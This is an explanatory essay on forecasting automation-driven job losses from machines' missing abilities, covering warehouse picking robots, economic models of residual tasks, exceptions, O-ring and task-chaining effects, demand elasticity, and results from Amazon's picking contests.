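# Forecasting Job Losses from Bottleneck Capabilities: Robot Grasping, Driverless Vehicles and Document Reading

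## What a bottleneck capability is and how a job forecast is built on one

A bottleneck capability is an ability that machines lack, which keeps people employed in an otherwise automated process. Some economists, technologists and journalists use the idea to predict job losses. They identify the missing ability, track how fast machines are improving at it, and expect the jobs to go once machines do it as well as people.

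Warehouse picking is the usual example. In the summer of 2006 Kiva Systems, which Amazon later bought, opened the first permanent installation of a new kind of warehouse. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes how it works. Small robots drive under shelving units about three feet square, lift them, and carry them to workers at stations around the edge of the floor. Lights and a laser pointer show the worker which item to take, and she puts it in a shipping carton. The robot then drives the shelf away while another moves in, so a new shelf face reaches her about every six seconds. In an older warehouse, an order for two books could pass through two pickers in different zones, someone who loaded the sorting machine, and a packer. In the Kiva system one worker fills the whole order. She handles at least twice as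 much as a picker who walks the aisles, and her job is now mostly reaching, grasping and placing.

A workflow is a whole chain of steps, such as the one that turns an order into a packed box. The residual task is the work people still do after machines have taken over the other steps. In this example, it is taking the items out of their bins. The bottleneck capability is what a machine would need to do that task too, which here is the ability to get one particular item out of a crowded bin without dropping or crushing it. Engineers use a standard test, called a benchmark, to compare machines on such an ability over time. An exception is an item that the robot cannot manage and passes to a person, and even a good picking robot will meet some. Displacement is a fall in an occupation's employment or paid hours caused by automation.

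### Why some tasks stay with people

The practice of splitting jobs into tasks and asking which ones a machine could do owes a lot to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, by the labour economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them into a program. People drive cars and read bad handwriting without being able to explain how, and the economists quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this point: "We can know more than we can tell." They also separated manual work from work with information, and predicted what computers would do in each of the four resulting categories. They classed picking and sorting as routine manual work, where they expected machines to replace a lot of labour, and truck driving as non-routine manual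 work, where they expected little effect either way.

Ten years on, the boxes looked different. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, pointed out that engineers now understood city driving and handwriting well enough to automate many tasks of both kinds. After a workshop with engineers at Oxford, they argued that what still stood in the way was a short list of "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They wrote output $Q$ as

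$$Q = (L_S + C)^{1-\beta} L_{NS}^{\beta}$$

where $C$ is computer capital, $L_S$ is labour that computers can replace, $L_{NS}$ is labour on tasks behind the bottlenecks, and $\beta$ sets how much weight that labour has. Inside the bracket, computers and people are interchangeable, so cheaper computing pushes people out of that work. Labour outside the bracket is safe until engineers solve the problem that protects it. This is the step that makes forecasting possible. The label "non-routine" carries no date, but engineers might solve a given problem in some particular year. Frey and Osborne, whose estimates of jobs at risk later drew heavy criticism, expected the speed at which engineers cleared the bottlenecks to decide how far computerisation would go this century.

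Frey and Osborne were cautious about work like picking. Robots handled irregular objects worse than people did, were unreliable across the many small variations of a task repeated thousands of times a day, and had trouble detecting and fixing their own mistakes, such as a dropped object. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that engineers would fully solve these problems within a decade or two.

Moravec's paradox is the usual explanation for why putting a book in a box should be harder to automate than bookkeeping. It holds that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could do as well as adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but that getting them to see and move about like a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has built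 a billion years of experience into the brain, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because people are not yet good at it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the paradox to the US labour market to score how far AI could take over the work of different occupations.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked for evidence for the paradox and reported in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that nobody had ever tested it. He argues that it appears to hold because of which tasks AI researchers choose to discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers find neither kind interesting. That leaves the tasks that fit the paradox. He also notes that computer vision, once a standard example of something hard for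 machines, improved abruptly around 2012 thanks to deep learning.

The paradox is a weak forecasting rule. It describes Kiva's warehouse fairly well, since software took over the routing and scheduling and left the manual work to people. But forecasters can't use it to predict when machines will gain a skill, and anyone who relied on it in 2011 would have expected machine vision to stay bad for a long time.

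### The method in five steps

To get a date, a forecaster has to measure something. Written out in full, the method goes like this:

1. List the steps of the workflow.
2. Find the step that still needs people.
3. Choose a measure of machine performance on that step.
4. Project when machines will match people on the measure.
5. Convert that date into a number of jobs lost.

Published forecasts are often less specific. Axios' *How the automation economy can turn human workers into robots* (2021) told readers to watch how quickly robots learn to match human workers at handling the uncertainty and fine hand work of e-commerce warehouses. This gives the residual task and the threshold but not the measure or the date. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, has proposed a measure, tasks per hour per dollar, which it compares to lumens for light bulbs. It argues that one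 can chart the progress of tasks in a way that one cannot chart jobs.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives a decent reason to single out the last task. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task and nineteen others still need the worker, it keeps paying the wage. If that task was the only one left, the firm saves the wage. So firms should try hardest to automate jobs where the least human work remains, and Imas thinks people should worry more about trucking and warehousing than they do. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a simpler version of the point in Fortune (2019), saying that toll booth operators are in trouble because their job has only one task.

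The last step is arithmetic, and it helps to see it. Let

$$L = \frac{Q\,m}{H}$$

where $L$ is the number of posts, $Q$ is output per day, $m$ is human minutes per unit of output, and $H$ is the number of minutes a day for which the firm staffs each post. Wurman and colleagues worked through an imaginary bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day over two eight-hour shifts, so $H$ is 960. With the older automation it needs about 75 people at a time to pick, sort and pack, which comes to 0.72 human minutes per box. With Kiva robots it needs 25, or 0.24 minutes per box. A forecaster who expects robots to take over the picking too would set $m$ to zero, leave $Q$ at 100,000, and report 25 more posts lost.

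### What a forecaster has to assume

Setting $m$ to zero is only right if picking is the sole residual task. In Kiva's warehouse, people also had to fill the shelves, and the bookseller sum leaves them out. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) reported in *Stow* that people at Amazon put items into the company's fabric shelving by hand more than 14 billion times a year. The team built a robot to do this, but a smaller manual task remains. A person takes each item out of a plastic tote, checks it for damage, and feeds three robot cells.

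Exceptions can keep $m$ well above zero even when there is no other task. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on handing human checks to AI agents, measures their effect by multiplying the share of the original working hours spent on the cases now left to people by the ratio of the new time per case to the old. If those cases used to take 40 per cent of the hours and each now takes 50 per cent longer, they take 60 per cent of the old total. The machine may still be finishing most of the cases, so a forecaster who counted cases rather than hours could think the job was nearly gone.

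A benchmark can also mislead if it is easier than the job. In Amazon's first picking contest, in 2015, robots had twenty minutes to take twelve items off a Kiva shelf, and all the items came from a set of 25 products that the organisers had chosen beforehand. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, called the task a simplified version of what warehouse workers do. A single Amazon warehouse holds more than a million different items, and new ones keep arriving, so a robot could match human scores on the 25 products and still be of little use there.

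Even if the measure is good and machines reach the human level, firms still have to buy them. *Position* (Lee, 2026) treats what AI can do and what people use it for as separate things to forecast, because cost, available data, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance all affect whether a capability gets used. Human level may not be the right threshold either. Amazon's engineers designed their stowing robot to run more than twenty hours a day, and at that rate a robot half as fast as a person does more than the person does in an eight-hour shift. Conversely, a robot that equals a person but takes ten years to pay for itself may find few buyers; the business case for a Kiva system usually promised the money back in one to three years. Slow adoption is probably part of why *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) calls decades of automation forecasts "directionally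 right but temporally wrong". Narayanan's example of such a delay is electric power, which took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

Firms can also change the steps in a job, so machines may take over the work before they acquire the ability that a forecaster is watching. Someone who saw people walking the aisles of a book warehouse in 2000 might have waited for a robot that could find its way by sight, but Kiva put bar-code stickers on the floor to guide its robots. Frey and Osborne use this as an example of sidestepping a perception problem. Autor and colleagues had noticed the same thing about cash machines, which cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation but have taken over much of what bank tellers did.

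Redesign can also change which people remain. Gupta and Kumar expect AI agents to take over whole office workflows, leaving a small team to handle exceptions. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans thinks the leftover work may become different jobs. If AI reads the scans, a hospital might combine a radiologist's consultations with oversight of the AI model in one broad role, or split them between two specialists. A forecaster who kept the old job description would misjudge either change.

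The remaining assumption is that output stays constant. Frey and Osborne said they were estimating only the jobs technology destroys, not those created when lower costs bring in new firms and demand. In the formula, if $m$ falls by two thirds, $Q$ has to triple to keep everyone employed. Some markets can grow that much, but many can't because buyers don't respond strongly enough to lower prices.

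### Three meanings of a lost job

A forecaster who gets all of this right can still be unclear about what "jobs lost" means. Wurman and colleagues concluded that their bookseller could run with 50 fewer employees and save $2 million a year. They had calculated a fall in hours per box, with the number of boxes unchanged. The result could be misread as 50 layoffs, but whether the bookseller dismisses anyone depends on what it does next.

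If sales are flat, the bookseller might dismiss 50 people from each shift, or it might not replace people who leave, in which case employment falls by the same amount without layoffs. If it instead triples its shipments to 300,000 boxes a day, it keeps all 75 posts. The old equipment would have required 225, so 150 posts are never created, and nobody can identify the people who would have held them. This case is plausible, since Wurman and colleagues recommended the system partly because a company could add robots as its orders grew.

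Layoffs make the news, but hiring that never happens can be detected only by estimating how many people the firm would otherwise have hired, and a change in hours per box may be visible only in the company's own records. Lee lists employment, hours and turnover as separate outcomes and notes that the available data measure all of them imperfectly. Gans adds that payroll may hardly change while the work itself changes a great deal. By the definition of displacement given above, the bookseller with flat sales has displaced workers and the one that tripled its shipments has not, although both use the same robots and both cut human time per box by two thirds.

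## What happens to a job when its last human task is automated

A robot that can pick nine items out of ten removes less than nine tenths of the human picking work. In a hypothetical warehouse, people pick 1,000 items in 240 minutes, or 0.24 minutes each. The firm buys a robot that handles 900 of them and passes the other 100 to a person. Those 100 take twice the old average time, or 48 minutes in total, because they are awkward to grip or because someone has to find out what the robot did with them. Watching and restarting the robot takes another 12 minutes, so human time falls by 75 per cent, to 60 minutes.

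If engineers then cut the exception rate from 10 per cent to 5, exceptions take 24 minutes and supervision still takes 12. The total is 36 minutes, 85 per cent less than at the start. The robot's success rate has risen only from 90 to 95 per cent, but the remaining workers have lost two fifths of their hours.

In general, the share of the old human time that remains is

$$\rho = cq + s$$

where $q$ is the exception rate, $c$ is the time an exception takes as a multiple of the old average (here 2), and $s$ is supervision as a share of the old human time (here 0.05). A benchmark tells a forecaster $q$ at best. With these values of $c$ and $s$, a robot that picks 525 of the 1,000 items saves no labour at all, so it could improve for years before anyone's hours changed. And a robot that never fails still leaves 5 per cent of the work, because someone has to watch it.

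An exception can be slow because it was always a slow case or because the machine has made it slower, and *The Last Human Gate* separates the two. A firm can measure the first before it buys anything by timing the work, marking the cases a machine would pass to a person, and adding up their hours. It has to try the machine to learn how much longer those cases will take after the machine has attempted them.

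The time people spend on exceptions and oversight can decide whether automation saves labour at all. In an example with made-up figures, 140 full-time staff review company projects. In two scenarios, AI takes over the same cases, leaving about a quarter that used to take 47 per cent of the hours. If these exceptions now take half as long as before, and people only glance at the rest, the organisation needs about 44 staff. If the exceptions take 50 per cent longer than before, and reviewing, correcting and maintaining the system all take a lot of work, it needs about 169.

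Upkeep also takes up a larger share of the work in small operations. In another of the paper's made-up examples, five reviews a month used to take a total of 120 hours of human time. With AI they take 174, including 66 hours spent keeping the system running. At 95 reviews a month, the same 66 hours are a small part of the total, and human time falls to 93 per cent of what it was without AI.

On this accounting, a firm's time records should show human minutes per unit falling gradually as the exception rate falls. Headcount would fall later and in jumps, since a site that needs 1.3 pickers at a time probably still employs two.

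### Why the standard for the last machine rises

The calculation above treats each item separately, which is reasonable for picking because dropping one book doesn't affect the next. The steps within a single order depend more on each other. If someone picks the wrong book, packing it carefully is a waste of time. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of work in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the result.

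Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use this model to ask what happens when machines take over some of the tasks. Imas and his co-author Soumitra Shukla go through the algebra. A worker has $h$ hours and a job of $n$ tasks. Each hour she spends on a task adds $a$ units of quality, so a task that gets $h_s$ hours has quality $ah_s$. Output is the product of the $n$ qualities. A product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so she gives every task $h/n$ hours, and output is

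$$Y_0 = \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n$$

The firm now automates $k$ of the tasks with machines that do them at quality $\theta$. The worker spreads the same $h$ hours over the $n-k$ tasks she has left:

$$Y_k = \theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Comparing the two, output rises if

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

The term $ah/n$ is the quality the worker used to achieve on each task, and the term after it is less than one. Output can therefore rise even if the machines do their tasks worse than she did, because she has more time for the tasks she still does. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

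Suppose a job has five tasks and $ah = 5$. At first the worker does each task at quality 1, and output is 1. If machines take over four of the tasks at quality $\theta$, she does the fifth at quality 5, and output becomes $5\theta^4$. This is more than 1 as long as $\theta$ is above about 0.67, so output can rise even if the machines do their tasks less well than she did.

But she now gives all her time to the last task and does it at quality 5. A machine that did it as well as she did at the start would cut output by four fifths. The same formulas give the quality that each additional machine needs if output is not to fall:

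| Tasks already automated | Quality of each task still done by hand | Quality the next machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

This is a problem for anyone who fixes "human level" at the start of a forecast and waits for machines to reach it. In the example, machines that reach the original human level on all five tasks should take over only three of them.

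However, automating the fifth task, unlike the first four, saves the worker's wage, so a machine can replace her without matching her quality. Suppose better machines have left her with only this task, each unit of quality adds $100 to daily sales, she costs $200 a day and a machine would cost $20. Replacing her saves $180 a day, which covers a loss of 1.8 units of quality. The machine therefore needs a quality of at least 3.2, well above her original 1 but well below her current 5. If competitors also automate and the price falls until a unit of quality adds only $60, a machine of quality 2 is enough. A higher wage also lowers the required quality, and the focus mechanism tends to raise wages.

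It is unclear how much of this applies to picking. The model assumes that five times the hours give five times the quality, which is roughly believable for one of Gans's examples, a lawyer who gets more time to think about strategy. A picker with more time picks more books, as the workers in Kiva's warehouses did, rather than picking each book better. The rising standard that robots must meet to replace her is therefore mostly speed, which a firm can match by buying more robots.

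Where the model does apply, a job's prospects look good before it disappears, because output per worker rises and pay often rises too. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, overstate displacement in such jobs. They also expect firms to automate in discrete steps, sometimes several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly.

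### Jobs with few tasks

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a simple formula for which jobs can be fully automated first. If machines can do a share $p$ of all tasks, and a job consists of $\tau$ core tasks drawn independently from all tasks, the chance that machines can do the entire job is $p^\tau$. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, this chance is 90 per cent for a job with one task, 59 per cent for a job with five and 12 per cent for a job with twenty. When they can do 99 per cent, the chance for a job with twenty tasks rises to 82 per cent. Jobs with many tasks are therefore safe for longer, but then most become fully automatable within a short stretch of technical progress.

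The formula's assumption that a job's tasks are automated independently is doubtful. The tasks in a warehouse job all need hands and eyes, so a robot that learns one of them probably has some of the abilities needed for the others. That makes complete automation more likely than the formula implies.

Imas and Shukla see the gain from automating a last task as another reason why jobs with few tasks are lost first. They contrast a management consultant, whose job combines seven or eight tasks, with warehouse workers and long-haul truck drivers, whose jobs have only a few. They predict that a job with few tasks can be at serious risk even while AI does none of them, if the technology is getting close to doing so.

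A reader of their essay drew a gloomier conclusion for people with complicated jobs. If firms invest only when one task is left, such workers will find themselves "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Progress elsewhere would gradually make their work easier to automate, and then firms would automate it overnight. This follows from the model, and it means rising pay isn't much comfort. But a whole occupation wouldn't be automated overnight. Firms differ in wages, size and the age of their equipment, so even if each one switches abruptly, they won't all switch in the same year. When the last task consists of separable cases, as picking does, a firm can also automate the easy ones first.

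A forecaster who believes this account should watch how many tasks people still do and whether firms are spending money to automate them, because employment and pay could look healthy until late in the process.

### A machine can take over a step it does badly

All of this assumes that firms judge each step by whether a machine does it well enough. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why they may not. In their model, a worker who gives AI a single step has to check the result. If she gives it several steps in a row, she checks only the final result, and if it is wrong, the AI starts again from the first step in the chain. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but requires no extra check.

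If $t$ is the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last step, and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are now its chances of getting each step right, a chain costs on average

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_m}$$

of the worker's time. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
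| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

Considered separately, steps 1 and 2 should go to a person and step 3 to AI. AI would need more than three attempts on average at step 2, which would take 11.7 units of time, against 6 by hand. This arrangement takes 35.4 units in total. If AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the final result, the job takes $4/(0.95 \times 0.30 \times 0.90)$, or 15.6 units.

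The AI takes over step 2 because it lies between steps 1 and 3. Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would cost 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately. But once step 2 is in the chain, including step 1 adds only 0.8 units and saves 25. No person does step 2 any more, even though the AI still fails at it seven times out of ten.

Firms can automate a task before machines match people at it, which is a serious problem for a forecast built on a bottleneck capability. The change can also be sudden. In a two-step version of the example, the firm uses no AI until its quality passes one threshold, then uses it only for the easy step. It adds the hard step once AI succeeds at it about 40 per cent of the time. Between these thresholds, improvements in AI don't change which steps people do.

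The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. They find that a firm uses AI for both easy steps if one directly follows the other, but uses no AI if easy and hard steps alternate.

The model assumes that a failed attempt does little harm, which is true of a draft report. But when a robot drops a jar of sauce, the jar breaks and someone has to clean up. Operators can let the robot retry a missed grasp, but retrying doesn't fix every failure. Chains are therefore a better guide to document processing than to warehouse work.

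Demirer and colleagues then looked for chains in data on what people use AI for. They took the lists of tasks for American occupations in O\*NET, a government database, and had a language model arrange each list in the order the tasks are done. They then marked the tasks that, according to Anthropic's Economic Index, AI was already doing. They repeated two of their three tests on a catalogue of business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

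In the occupational data, AI's tasks were clustered. The average run of consecutive AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random, though most runs were still a single task. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, with controls for the kind of work, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference. The effect of adjacent tasks is fairly large, given that AI does only 13 per cent of the tasks in the data.

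The test of whether automation is held back when the steps AI can do are scattered gave mixed results. In the business processes, AI did less of the work where these steps were more scattered, even when their share of the process was the same. In the occupations, the researchers found no clear effect. They suggest that the order assigned by the language model was too rough to reveal one, which is plausible but also suits their hypothesis. They describe all these results as associations. People may use AI for neighbouring tasks simply because the tasks are alike in ways the controls miss, and none of the tests measures jobs.

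If chains do work this way, a forecaster should track AI use in the steps on either side of the bottleneck. Heavy use there would be a warning even while machines scored badly on the bottleneck itself.

### When cheaper output saves the jobs

Whether sales grow enough to offset a fall in the minutes of human work per unit depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Imas and Shukla give the usual rule that employment grows if elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below.

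In the invented warehouse, human time per item fell by 75 per cent. To keep the example simple, assume that labour is the only cost and the firm passes on the whole saving, so the price falls to a quarter of what it was. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, sales double and total hours fall by half. With an elasticity of 1, sales quadruple and hours don't change. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise eightfold and hours double.

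But picking is only a small part of the price of a book. If it accounts for a fifth of the price, a 75 per cent saving on picking lowers the price by 15 per cent, even if the robots are free. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 28 per cent, and the pickers keep less than a third of their hours. Keeping all their hours would require an elasticity of about 8.5. The rule that an elasticity above one protects jobs works for labour that makes up most of the cost, but it is much too optimistic for a residual task, which is often a small part of the cost by the time other steps are automated.

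Sales can also grow for reasons unrelated to the robots, such as people buying more things online, and this can hide the reduction in human work per unit for years. Before jobs fell, a forecaster would see output growing faster than human minutes per unit were shrinking. Jobs would start to fall when sales growth slowed, possibly in a year when the technology didn't change.

### Whether the remaining work needs more skill

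So far we have treated workers as interchangeable. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on an occupation depends on who can do the remaining work. If machines take the simple tasks, the rest of the job is harder and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the difficult tasks has the opposite effect, because more people can then do the job.

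The main example is a pair of clerical occupations that both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them to solve problems. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18, adjusted for inflation. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part of their work, such as computing prices, and were left mainly with counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the similar example of taxi drivers, whose street knowledge lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Their pay fell and their number grew.

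Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They scored each task by the words in its description, counting rare words specific to a field as a sign of expertise, and compared the tasks of 1977 with those of 2018. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that came to need more expertise, and the reverse held in those that came to need less. Separately from this effect, occupations that lost tasks shrank.

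The link with pay is more convincing than the explanation for employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because software raised their productivity faster than demand for their work grew. They rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity above one. Similarly, much of the growth in inventory clerks could have come from the growth of warehousing, which would have needed more of them whatever their skills.

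Even so, the argument matters for picking because it contradicts the O-ring model's prediction about pay. Gans and Goldfarb predict that as machines take over the rest of a workflow, the worker who does the remaining task should become more valuable. Autor and Thompson predict that she should earn less if almost anyone can do that task. The case of inventory clerks supports Autor and Thompson's prediction. A forecaster following such a job might see years of growing employment and weak pay before the last task was automated. The weak pay would itself delay automation by making robots a poorer investment.

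Automation can affect the same occupation in opposite ways at different times. Autor and Thompson (2026) suggest in *Beyond Job Displacement* that Amazon's computer systems first removed much of the judgement from warehouse work, and that its robots may now remove the simple physical part. The remaining jobs would be fewer, more technical and better paid.

### If the last physical task stays hard

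The economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy in which AI can do any work given enough computing power. As computing grows, the share of national income that goes to labour falls towards zero. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption: physical tasks need far more computing than mental ones. Output is

$$Y = A\,X_c^{1-\beta} X_p^{\beta}$$

where $X_c$ is mental work, $X_p$ is physical work and $A$ is general productivity. As in Frey and Osborne's equation, $\beta$ is the weight of the work behind the bottleneck. If no amount of computing can do some essential physical task, people go on doing it, and labour's share of income settles at $\beta$ however much computing there is. People also keep some of the physical work if the task is merely very expensive to automate and computing stops growing before it can cover the cost.

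If automating a task takes a finite amount of computing, and computing keeps growing, the protection is temporary. Bara's numerical example gives mental and physical work equal weight and assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, and that computing grows by 22 per cent a year. In the example, labour's share falls to a half after about 11.5 years, when machines take over mental work, and to zero after about 92 years, when they take over physical work.

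The 92-year estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate and the assumed gap. If computing doubled every year, the wait would be 27 years. If engineers also found ways to do physical work with a thousandth of the computing, it would be 17 years. The result also does not imply that any particular occupation is safe. Labour could keep the same share of income even if robots replaced every picker, as long as some other essential physical work, such as repairing the robots, still needed people.

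## Robot grasping in contests and laboratories since 2015

Bara had to assume how much harder physical work is for machines than mental work, but there are measurements for warehouse picking. Engineers have tested picking robots in public since 2015 and recorded how fast they work and how often they fail, sometimes with a human time for comparison. A forecaster estimating when robots will reach human-level picking would extrapolate from these scores.

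### Why varied items are hard to grasp

A picking robot first has to find the right item, but two units of the same product can look different. At Amazon's 2015 contest, Correll and colleagues report, some of the rubber ducks came in a plastic bag and some didn't, and the crayon boxes had two designs. The organisers let each team choose which version to use, which a warehouse can't do. Clutter also makes recognition harder, because items hide each other.

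The robot also needs to know how far away the item is. Many depth cameras project infrared light onto the scene. Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) report in *Cartman* that theirs gave bad readings for some black, shiny and transparent items. When the robot had no usable reading, it aimed at the middle of the item in the colour picture and moved straight down until a sensor registered contact.

Teams also had to choose between suction and fingers. A suction cup needs only one patch of fairly smooth surface, whereas fingers need two opposite sides and enough room to reach them. Of the 25 teams that answered a survey after the 2015 contest, eight of the nine that used suction scored points, compared with five of the sixteen that relied on fingers. But suction fails on a wire-mesh pencil cup because air leaks through the mesh, and a book lifted by its cover falls open. Morrison's team gave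 its robot both a suction cup and a pair of flat pincers, and specified in advance which items needed the pincers, such as gloves and marbles.

Cameras can't show how slippery an item is or how hard the gripper is pressing on it. People sense this by touch, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview by Grid Robotics, notes that they correct their grip within tens of milliseconds. The contest robots had almost nothing comparable. A pressure sensor could confirm that the suction cup had sealed, and scales under the bin could show that the right weight had left it, but neither could detect a gripper crushing a packet of biscuits.

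Robots also struggle when grasping an object requires contact with its surroundings. To get a tightly wedged book off a shelf, a person tilts it and slides it against its neighbours. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, describe software that treated such contact as a collision to avoid, and so rejected many of its targets.

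Engineers disagree about which difficulty matters most. *Robots Assembling Machines* (2019) describes Amazon's contest as mainly a test of recognition, since suction could lift the vast majority of the items. But Morrison and colleagues recorded more failures from gripping than from recognition. In a day of testing, their robot failed to grip an item 168 times. Bad recognition caused 28 per cent of these failures. In 55 per cent, the robot had identified the item and could reach it, but the grip failed. The choice of items probably explains the disagreement, since almost half of those in the day-long test needed pincers, and one pair of scissors accounted for 40 per cent of the failed grips. Picking therefore has no single bottleneck capability, because the missing ability depends on the items in the bin.

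### The Amazon Picking Challenge

The 2015 contest drew 26 teams. The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one in the twenty minutes allowed, a rate of 30 items an hour. Correll and colleagues put the failure rate at 16 per cent and estimated that a person doing a harder version of the job handles about 400 items an hour with very few errors.

The other teams did much worse. All 26 teams together picked 36 correct items, and about half of them scored nothing. One robot wound its vacuum hose around its arm. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the hall's lights. Correll and colleagues still concluded that this kind of warehouse work could "believably be automated using existing or near-future technologies".

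Amazon made the 2016 contest harder, with fuller bins and 39 products, and added a stowing event, in which robots moved items from a container to the shelf. Team Delft, from the Netherlands, won both events. According to Hernandez and colleagues, its robot stowed 11 of 12 items in seven minutes but picked only 9 of 12 in nearly fifteen minutes. The robot could start stowing with whatever lay on top of the pile, but it had to pick particular items and moved five others out of the way to reach them.

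The winning score for picking fell from 78 per cent of the available points in 2015 to 57 per cent in 2016, but the average for the ten best teams rose by 38 per cent. The robots had improved, so the winning score alone was a misleading measure of progress.

For the 2017 contest, Amazon replaced half the items with ones the teams first saw 45 minutes before each run. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision won overall with Cartman, a robot that slides along straight rails instead of bending an arm. In the final, Cartman stowed 14 of 16 items and then picked all nine of the ordered items available, taking 27 minutes in total.

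Cartman won the final although 63 per cent of its grasp attempts succeeded, compared with almost 80 per cent for two other robots. One of those two incurred so many penalties that it finished with 30 points to Cartman's 272. Morrison and colleagues credit their win largely to error recovery. Cartman weighed each item it lifted, checked again if the weight was wrong, and retried failed grasps. Amazon's *Australian Centre for Robotic Vision from Australia Wins Grand Championship* (2017) names two other teams as winners of the separate picking and stowing events, so the ranking depended on the task even within one contest.

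In the day-long test, Cartman made 863 attempts to grasp 17 different items over 7.2 hours and succeeded 622 times, or 72 per cent. The robot recovered from most of its 241 failures without help, and people had to correct only ten of them, about one for every 62 successful grasps. Grasp success, which engineers usually report, is therefore a poor substitute for the exception rate. A forecaster who relied on it here could wrongly put the exception rate at 28 per cent.

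Amazon stopped holding the contest after 2017, though robots had not caught up with people. Morrison and colleagues put Cartman at about 120 picks an hour, against 400 for a person, but the 120 counted attempts, and Cartman completed only 86 an hour.

### Higher speeds on easier tasks

Laboratories soon reported much higher speeds. *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (2020) reports results for Dex-Net 4.0, a system that uses a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper to clear heaps of unfamiliar objects. It made over 300 picks an hour on standard objects, with a success rate above 95 per cent. On objects its developers had labelled "adversarial", the success rate could drop to 63 per cent.

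*Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019) describes a robot that learned from its own attempts. It made 425 picks an hour when taking ten objects out of a bin of twenty. Its success rate was 96.6 per cent on that task and 99.8 per cent with a single object in the bin. The robot in *Pickalo* (2026) made 578 picks an hour with one kind of industrial part and 616 with another, at success rates of about 98 per cent.

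Whether these speeds match a person's depends on which estimate of human speed is used. The 2019 paper gives a figure of around 600 picks an hour, 50% more than the estimate from the Amazon contest. Its robot is slightly faster than the contest's estimate but much slower than the paper's own.

The task had also changed. Filling an order requires piece-picking, or taking particular items out of mixed stock, but Dex-Net could take whichever object offered the best grip, and the Pickalo robot handled only three types of part. Pickalo's success rate also counts a part as picked however it lands, and excludes cycles in which the software found no safe grasp, which were about 4 per cent of cycles for one part.

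Such scores also do not carry over well to other laboratories. *Seg2Grasp* (2026) reports a rerun of Dex-Net 4.0 on different equipment. The depth readings were noisy, and the system picked only 10 to 15 objects, with up to 75 attempts allowed in each trial.

A robot can have a perfect success rate even if many of its attempts fail. In *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (2026), a robot placed two kinds of machine part in a tray, ten times each, with a "100% success rate". It needed an average of 2.2 grasps for one part and 3.3 for the other, so fewer than half its grasps ended with a part correctly in place. *Picking Bins Empty* (2026) reports both the share of parts removed from the bin and the share of grasps that worked. But when parts of one type became entangled, a person put them back in the bin by hand, and neither measure includes that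 person's time.

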